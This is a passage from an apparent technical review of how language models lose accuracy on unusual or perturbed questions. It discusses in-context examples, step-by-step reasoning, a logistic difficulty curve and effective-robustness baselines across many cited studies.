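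The most recent of these experiments also found that examples can lower accuracy. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 60 kinds of university science problem and told it to reason step by step. Adding ten solved versions of the same problem, with numbers and answers but no working, lowered accuracy in economics from 88.3% to 72.7% and raised it in geoscience from 55.3% to 68.7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 73.2% to 71.8%. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also got worse in economics and better in geoscience.

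In one economics problem, GPT-5.2 had to calculate the benefit to buyers in a market with two firms. Without examples, it derived a formula and got the correct answer, 1,481.5. With examples, it calculated the quantity sold correctly but then interpolated linearly between two of the example answers and got 1,544.8.

Jang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to this switch from recalling formulas to fitting numbers, but the switch accounts for only about half of the fall in economics. The responses that still relied on formulas also became less accurate, dropping from 88.3% to 78.2%. If they had stayed as accurate as before, overall accuracy would have been about 81%. In geoscience, the model often recalled the right formula but used the wrong convention for one of its terms, and the examples supplied the right convention.

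Worked examples had a much larger effect when they matched the question. Accuracy was 98.6% to 99.7% with examples of the same problem, and 62.2% to 85.6% with examples of other problems. When the problem was the same, though, the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers.

The experiment shows that examples still change how recent models work, but it used standard textbook problems, so it can't show whether examples would help GPT-5.2 with unusual requests. For a flight request, a useful example might supply a convention, such as taking a minimum price literally. A misleading example might encourage the model to pick the flight most like the one in the example.

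### When the model has to infer the rule

Reasoning seems to help much less when the model has to work out the rule from examples alone than when the request states the conditions, as in the flight test. Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on nine sets of such problems in *The Curse of CoT* (2025), including puzzles with coloured grids and translation into invented languages. The examples showed only inputs and outputs. Direct answers were on average 5.1 points more accurate than answers given after step-by-step reasoning. On the two tests where the researchers varied the number of examples, the difference grew as they added more.

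Part of the problem was the extra text between the examples and the answer. Accuracy generally fell when the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. It rose when the researchers moved the models' reasoning ahead of the examples.

The models were also poor at stating the rule. On one of the invented languages, they both stated and applied the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time, yet 16.7% of their answers after step-by-step reasoning were right. They must often have picked up the pattern without being able to describe it.

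Reasoning models also scored poorly. On three of the tests, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 26.5% with direct answers, and o1-mini averaged 18.7%. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much text.

Errors in the examples also do more harm in this kind of task. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that accuracy fell substantially when even one of eight examples contained random errors. Zheng and Saparov disturbed all eight of their examples without hurting accuracy, because the solutions remained correct and each question could be solved without the examples.

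### The four prompts, filled in

Tests with unusual questions provide some evidence about each of the four prompts needed to explain the flight-booking result, but the evidence comes from different models and tests.

| Example | Reasoning | Result on unusual questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No clean test. Solved exam questions did not reliably reduce losses from disturbed wording, but the models may have reasoned anyway | Six downloadable models |
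| Ordinary | Yes | Irrelevant sentences still cost 22.6 points (Shi and colleagues) | code-davinci-002 |
| | | Synonyms still cost about 10 to 12 points (Zheng and Saparov) | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| | | The original puzzle added 5.2 points on its altered version (Yan and colleagues) | Nine models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Matching | No | The gap narrowed by only 0.4 points (Ghosh and colleagues) | Seven models, including GPT-4o |
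| | | Accuracy on inverse-scaling tasks rose by 9.8 points | PaLM 540B |
| Matching | Yes | The loss from irrelevant sentences shrank by about a fifth (Shi and colleagues) | code-davinci-002 |
| | | Accuracy on disturbed questions rose by 3.5 points (Zheng and Saparov) | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| | | One altered puzzle added 3.8 points and five added 10.3 (Yan and colleagues) | Nine models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 |
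| | | Accuracy on inverse-scaling tasks rose by another 11.5 points | PaLM 540B |
| | | The gap between regular and atypical flight requests narrowed | Five models, including GPT-4 Turbo |
| | | Examples with irrelevant remarks did not help on GSM-NoOp | Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 |

The best evidence that matching examples help comes from tests of code-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, because those tests changed only the content of the examples and kept the reasoning the same. Only PaLM 540B was given the same matching example with and without reasoning, and both the example and the reasoning helped on average.

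Only Yan and colleagues tested reasoning models with both ordinary and matching examples. Their ordinary example was a version of the puzzle the model had to solve, and their matching example was a different puzzle. A fairer comparison would use two examples that are equally similar to the question, only one of which contains the same kind of oddity.

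## What the experiments share, and why stronger models can lose more

Stronger models lost more accuracy on some tests but not on others. In the table, the share of accuracy a model lost is measured as a fraction of its accuracy above chance, and the accuracy ranges leave out models that did little better than guessing.

| Experiment | Oddity | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost by stronger models | Share lost by stronger models | Prompt | Effect of reasoning | Effect of example choice |
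|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking (Kohli and colleagues) | Unusual wishes | 34–65% | More | No clear order | Direct, or one example with reasoning | Loss shrank, but the prompt also gained an example | Not tested |
| Exam questions (Kostić and colleagues) | Synonyms | 39–86% | More, then level | Smaller at the top | No examples | Not tested | Not tested |
| School arithmetic (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Irrelevant sentence | 8–95% | More, then fewer | Larger, then smaller | Eight examples with reasoning | Not tested | No gain for two small models, large gains for some weak ones |
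| Rebuilt arithmetic (Qu and Gomes) | Irrelevant sentence | 13–95% | More without reasoning, fewer with it | Smaller | No examples | More points lost, smaller share | Not tested |
| Disturbed prompts (Romanou and colleagues) | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | 44–82% | Weakest model lost most | Weakest model lost most | Mostly no examples | Slightly smaller loss in one model | Adding examples gave no reliable gain |
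| Contest tasks (PaLM models) | Familiar answer is wrong | 1 to 540 billion parameters | Larger models often scored lower, then partly recovered | – | With and without an example | 11.5 points gained on average | 9.8 points gained from adding one |
| Distracting arithmetic (Shi and colleagues) | Irrelevant sentence | 95%, one model | – | – | One example with reasoning | Not separated | Matching example recovered about a fifth of the loss |
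| Altered puzzles (Yan and colleagues) | Familiar puzzle, changed | 79% on average | Not compared | Not compared | With and without examples | Not separated | Five altered puzzles recovered about a fifth of the loss |

Much of this disagreement could arise even if an oddity made a question harder by exactly the same amount for every model.

### The same extra difficulty for every model

Suppose that a model's ability t and a question's difficulty b are numbers on the same scale. The model knows the answer with probability s(t − b), where s is the logistic function:

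s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, this probability is one half. With lucky guesses included, accuracy is:

p = c + (1 − c) s(t − b)

Exam designers use the same kind of curve for human candidates. Now suppose that an oddity raises b by 0.3 on a test with five options. These are the results for five models of increasing ability:

| t − b | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the oddity | Decline (points) | Share lost above chance | Log-odds decline |
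|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23.8% | 22.8% | 0.9 | 25.0% | 0.3 |
| −1 | 41.5% | 37.1% | 4.4 | 20.4% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 60.0% | 54.0% | 6.0 | 14.9% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | 5.0 | 8.6% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 95.0% | 1.2 | 1.6% | 0.3 |

The third model loses more than six times as many points as the first, although the unusual request adds the same difficulty for both. A little extra difficulty changes the result only on questions near the limit of a model's ability. A weak model fails most questions anyway, and a very strong one still answers most of them correctly.

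For a small increase in difficulty δ, the decline is approximately:

δ(1 − c)k(1 − k)

Here k is the fraction of answers the model knows. The product k(1 − k) is largest when k is one half, which corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of 60% with five options, 62.5% with four and 50% when guesses never succeed. Stronger models lose more percentage points below that accuracy and fewer above it.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which AI agents study land change in satellite records, gives a rough count of such borderline questions. Each model attempted 226 questions three times. Each of the six leading models got between 11 and 28 questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. Claude Haiku 5.5, which was right on 62% of attempts, had mixed results on 83 questions, and GPT-6 Luna, which was right on 40%, had mixed results on 100. The number fell to 53 for the weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Flash,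 which was right on 31% of attempts.

Ackerman and colleagues found both sides of the curve with the same seven models. They changed the wording of questions and measured how far the score on each question moved in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on Cohen's h. On PopQA, a set of hard trivia questions, accuracy ranged from 13% to 39%, and the average movement rose from 0.06 for the weakest model to 0.16 for the strongest. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%, and the average movement fell from 0.11 for the weakest model to 0.04 for the strongest. Their measure counts gains as well as losses, so it measures instability rather than overall loss of accuracy.

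The choice of measure therefore depends on an assumption about how the oddity affects accuracy. If it adds the same difficulty for every model, all models show the same decline in log-odds, but strong models lose a smaller share of their accuracy above chance and so look more robust than weak ones. If it makes a fixed fraction of the questions unanswerable, as the synonyms may have done, all models lose the same share.

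### How well the curve fits

The next table compares the actual declines with those the curve predicts. Each test has its own added difficulty, chosen to best fit the models in the earlier tables. For the flight test, those are the five models that scored well above chance. The chance level is 20% for flights, 25% for exams and zero for arithmetic.

| Test and added difficulty | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Actual decline | Predicted decline |
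|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, 0.19 | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | −1.6 | 2.0 |
| | Gemini Pro | 42.8% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B | 45.8% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 64.7% | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Irrelevant sentence, 2.30 | Gemma 2B | 8.2% | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| | Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 24.9 | 34.6 |
| | Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 62.7 | 51.2 |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 58.3 | 45.2 |
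| | o1-preview | 92.7% | 15.3 | 36.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 94.9% | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| Exam synonyms, 0.53 | Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| | GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 7.0 |

Almost all the flight-booking models are on the rising side of the curve, so stronger models should lose more points there. Only Llama 3.1 8B is far from its predicted loss, by 2.6 standard errors before allowing for repeated requests. GPT-4 Turbo lost two points more than predicted, which could easily be chance.

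The assumption that every model loses the same share of its above-chance accuracy fits these results about as well as the curve does. Testing a newer model could help show which is right. If the model scored 95% on regular requests, the curve predicts a drop of about 1 point, while a constant loss of 11.6% of above-chance accuracy predicts a drop of 8.7 points.

In the arithmetic results, the loss rises and then falls as models get stronger. A large increase in difficulty moves the peak towards stronger models, because a model needs a lot of spare ability to absorb it. With an increase of 2.3, the predicted peak is at an ordinary accuracy of 76%, close to where the actual losses were largest. But the actual losses rise and fall more steeply than predicted. The weakest models may have lost less because the few problems they solved were very easy.

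The curve also cannot explain why models with similar ordinary accuracy lost such different amounts. It predicts a loss of 39 points for GPT-4o mini, which lost 38, and 45 points for Gemma 2 27B, which lost 58. o1-preview lost less than half of what the curve predicts.

On the reworded exams, the loss levelled off where the curve predicts a fall. A mixture of easy and hard questions would flatten the top of the curve, but on both sides. After correction for guessing, Gemma 3 1B scored 18% and GPT-OSS-120b scored 81%. These scores are about equally far from the middle, so the curve predicts similar losses, but GPT-OSS-120b lost more than three times as many points. The results are better explained if rewording spoils a fixed fraction of the questions, because a stronger model then has more correct answers to lose.

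Another weakness is that the curve reduces every oddity to a single number. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) gives this simplification some support. It found that small changes such as replacing spaces with tabs had only minor effects, and it suggests that different disturbances are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. The models' consistency also exceeded the level chance would explain, by an average of 43 points on film reviews and 63 on BoolQ.

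Two other experiments are evidence against the simplification. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of either the words or the tokens in texts given to GPT-2, a small early model. The two changes altered the model's output by about the same amount, but replacing tokens made the text much harder for it to predict. In Romanou and colleagues' experiment, padding hurt Llama 3.1 8B far more than GPT-5, while damaged words hurt both about equally. Assigning one difficulty to each disturbance and one ability to each model cannot reproduce that pattern.

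### What a better prompt changes

A prompt can reduce the loss by changing the model's accuracy on ordinary requests, which moves it to a flatter part of the curve, or by making the unusual part of the request easier. Log-odds help distinguish these two effects.

With direct prompting, atypical flight requests were 0.29 harder than regular ones for GPT-4 Turbo. The shorter worked example raised its accuracy on regular requests from 64.7% to 67.8%. If the added difficulty had stayed at 0.29, the decline on atypical requests would have shrunk only from 5.9 points to 5.8. It actually shrank to 2.2 points, which corresponds to an added difficulty of 0.11. The higher regular accuracy therefore explains almost none of the smaller decline, although the change in the decline is only borderline statistically significant. In contrast, Mixtral's longer prompt reduced the decline mostly by lowering the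 model's accuracy to a flatter part of the curve.

Qu and Gomes's results show why reasoning can make a model more accurate and still increase the points it loses. On the log-odds scale, the irrelevant sentence added about as much difficulty for Llama 3.3 70B as for Gemma 2 9B, but it added more than twice as much for both models when they reasoned. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps may get it wrong with or without the irrelevant sentence. When it does write out the steps, it can calculate correctly, but the irrelevant sentence can then lead it to make an unnecessary subtraction.

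This makes it hard to predict from one test whether reasoning will help on another. Checking each condition of a flight request may stop a model from overlooking an unusual one, while working through an arithmetic problem step by step gives it more chances to use an irrelevant number.

### Comparing models with a baseline

Researchers in image recognition faced the same measurement problem before language models became widespread. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of images and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new images, but it loses almost three times as many points. To judge whether it is unusually fragile, we need to know how much a typical model with 90% accuracy on the original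 images would lose.

They answered this by fitting a line to the results of 78 standard models, with both accuracies on a log-odds scale. If β(x) is the accuracy on the new images that the line predicts for ordinary accuracy x, a model's effective robustness is:

ρ = p₂ − β(p₁)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however many points it loses. The line fitted almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as an older one. People classify the two sets about equally well, so harder pictures don't fully explain the models' lower accuracy on the new set. Most methods meant to improve robustness left models on the line, but training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes moved them 1 to 2 points above it.

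If an oddity adds the same difficulty for every model, the line on log-odds axes has a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that stronger models have a larger decline in log-odds. For the five flight-booking models that scored well above chance, the best-fitting slope after correction for guessing is 0.80, or 0.91 without Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 Turbo lost the most points but lies 0.3 points above the five-model line, and no model is more than 1.4 points from it. Five models are far too few for a reliable baseline, but these results are not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo is unusually fragile for its level of accuracy.

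Taori and colleagues also warn that effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. They therefore also measure relative robustness, the change a method makes to accuracy on the unusual set. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberate image tampering were on average 6.7 points above the line. But such training lowered the accuracy of one common type of model on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Mixtral's longer flight-booking prompt would also fail this second check.

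*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and found similarly straight lines on many pairs of image sets. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. Results on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data did not fall on a straight line. Models that scored 95% on familiar slides scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on the new ones.

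*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the closest equivalent for language models. It evaluated over 350 question-answering models, with SQuAD as the ordinary test and 15 other question sets as the new ones. Accuracy on SQuAD again predicted most of the results on the new sets, and model size had no strong relationship with effective robustness.

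The main exception involved how the models had learned the task. Models given the question in a prompt, with or without solved examples, did better on the new sets than models retrained on SQuAD that had equal SQuAD accuracy. The best retrained model scored more than ten points higher than the best prompted one on SQuAD but about the same on the new sets, so it lost more. Because this comparison was between prompting and retraining, it doesn't show that a prompt with solved examples is better than one without.

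### What makes the unusual questions harder

The curve shows how the same added difficulty can lower a stronger model's accuracy by more points than a weaker model's. It doesn't show where the difficulty comes from, since a habit, an extra step or an unfamiliar word could each add the same amount.

A model that relies on habits learned in training should make mistakes by giving the familiar answer. Such habits can also push accuracy below chance, which added difficulty alone cannot do. PaLM's results on famous quotations showed both signs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in machine learning more generally, models with higher ordinary accuracy can do worse on unusual data when their training data contain errors and many irrelevant features. The irrelevant features help a model fit the errors, which does serious harm only when those features change.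 Such conditions could make stronger models more dependent on habit, but the flight results can be explained without this.

A model that saw the test questions during training would have an advantage only on the original versions. Memorisation could therefore explain some of the loss on MMLU, whose questions have been public for years. But reordering the sentences lowered accuracy by only 1.64 points, and a model that had memorised the exact wording should have trouble with that too. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the flight results, because the same program generated the regular and atypical requests. It is a poor explanation for the loss from irrelevant sentences in arithmetic as well, because the comparison set also had new names and numbers.

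A milder version of this explanation is more plausible. Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of some GPT models fell as the number of SQuAD examples used to retrain them rose from 16 to 1,024. Training a model on many exam-style questions may likewise raise its score on ordinary questions more than on unusual ones. If so, the size of the loss should depend on how closely a model's training resembled the test, and two equally accurate models could lose very different amounts of accuracy.

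If the unusual questions are more complicated or partly spoiled, people should lose accuracy on them too. Testing people ruled out extra difficulty for the altered riddles, but no one has run a similar test on the flight requests or the exam questions with synonyms. Complexity may therefore explain part of the loss on the flight requests, and spoiled questions may explain most of the loss on the exams.

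If models really differ in how well they cope with disturbances, models with equal starting scores should lose different amounts. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found this in ten frontier models working as agents. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on undisturbed tasks from one benchmark, but Qwen lost almost three times as much when the researchers disturbed the agents' interactions. The starting scores are imprecise because they come from only 25 tasks. *EarthRecord* has a similar pair. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash were both right on about 81% of attempts, but Astra was right on some attempts and wrong on others for 18 questions, compared with 49 for DeepSeek Flash.

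Training after the initial stage may explain some of these differences. Kodavali and Singh found that models trained to follow instructions were more robust than their base versions on a test of instruction-following. However, a model that is robust on one test may not be on another. In *AgentPerturb*, Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on the first benchmark but ranked in the middle on the second.

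### Near the ceiling

The strongest current models answer most easy questions correctly, so an ordinary decline in percentage points can no longer be large. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for remaining failures by testing consistency across 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

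The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Over repeated tries, each solved every group at least once. But when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, they averaged only 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy would get four in a row right 92% of the time, and one with 96% accuracy would do so 85% of the time. The second model makes twice as many errors, so a difference of two points on one try becomes a difference of seven over four tries. Requiring consistency therefore makes it easier to see differences between models whose accuracy is near 100%.

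The gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. In the 12 models whose results the researchers highlight, the score for solving a group at least once was always at least 98.5%, while the score for solving it consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. So the most consistent models had by far the smallest gaps, the opposite of the pattern on flights. But this gap measures unreliability on easy questions, not the difference between ordinary and unusual ones.

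Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so models are probably more reliable on everyday easy questions than these scores suggest. Taori and colleagues saw a more extreme effect of selection on a set of images chosen because one model, ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on that set, and accuracy rose steeply among stronger models.

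Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. *EarthRecord* found a similar weakness. Requiring the six leading models to be right on all three attempts lowered their scores by 6.8 points on mapping questions and 2.4 points on questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data.
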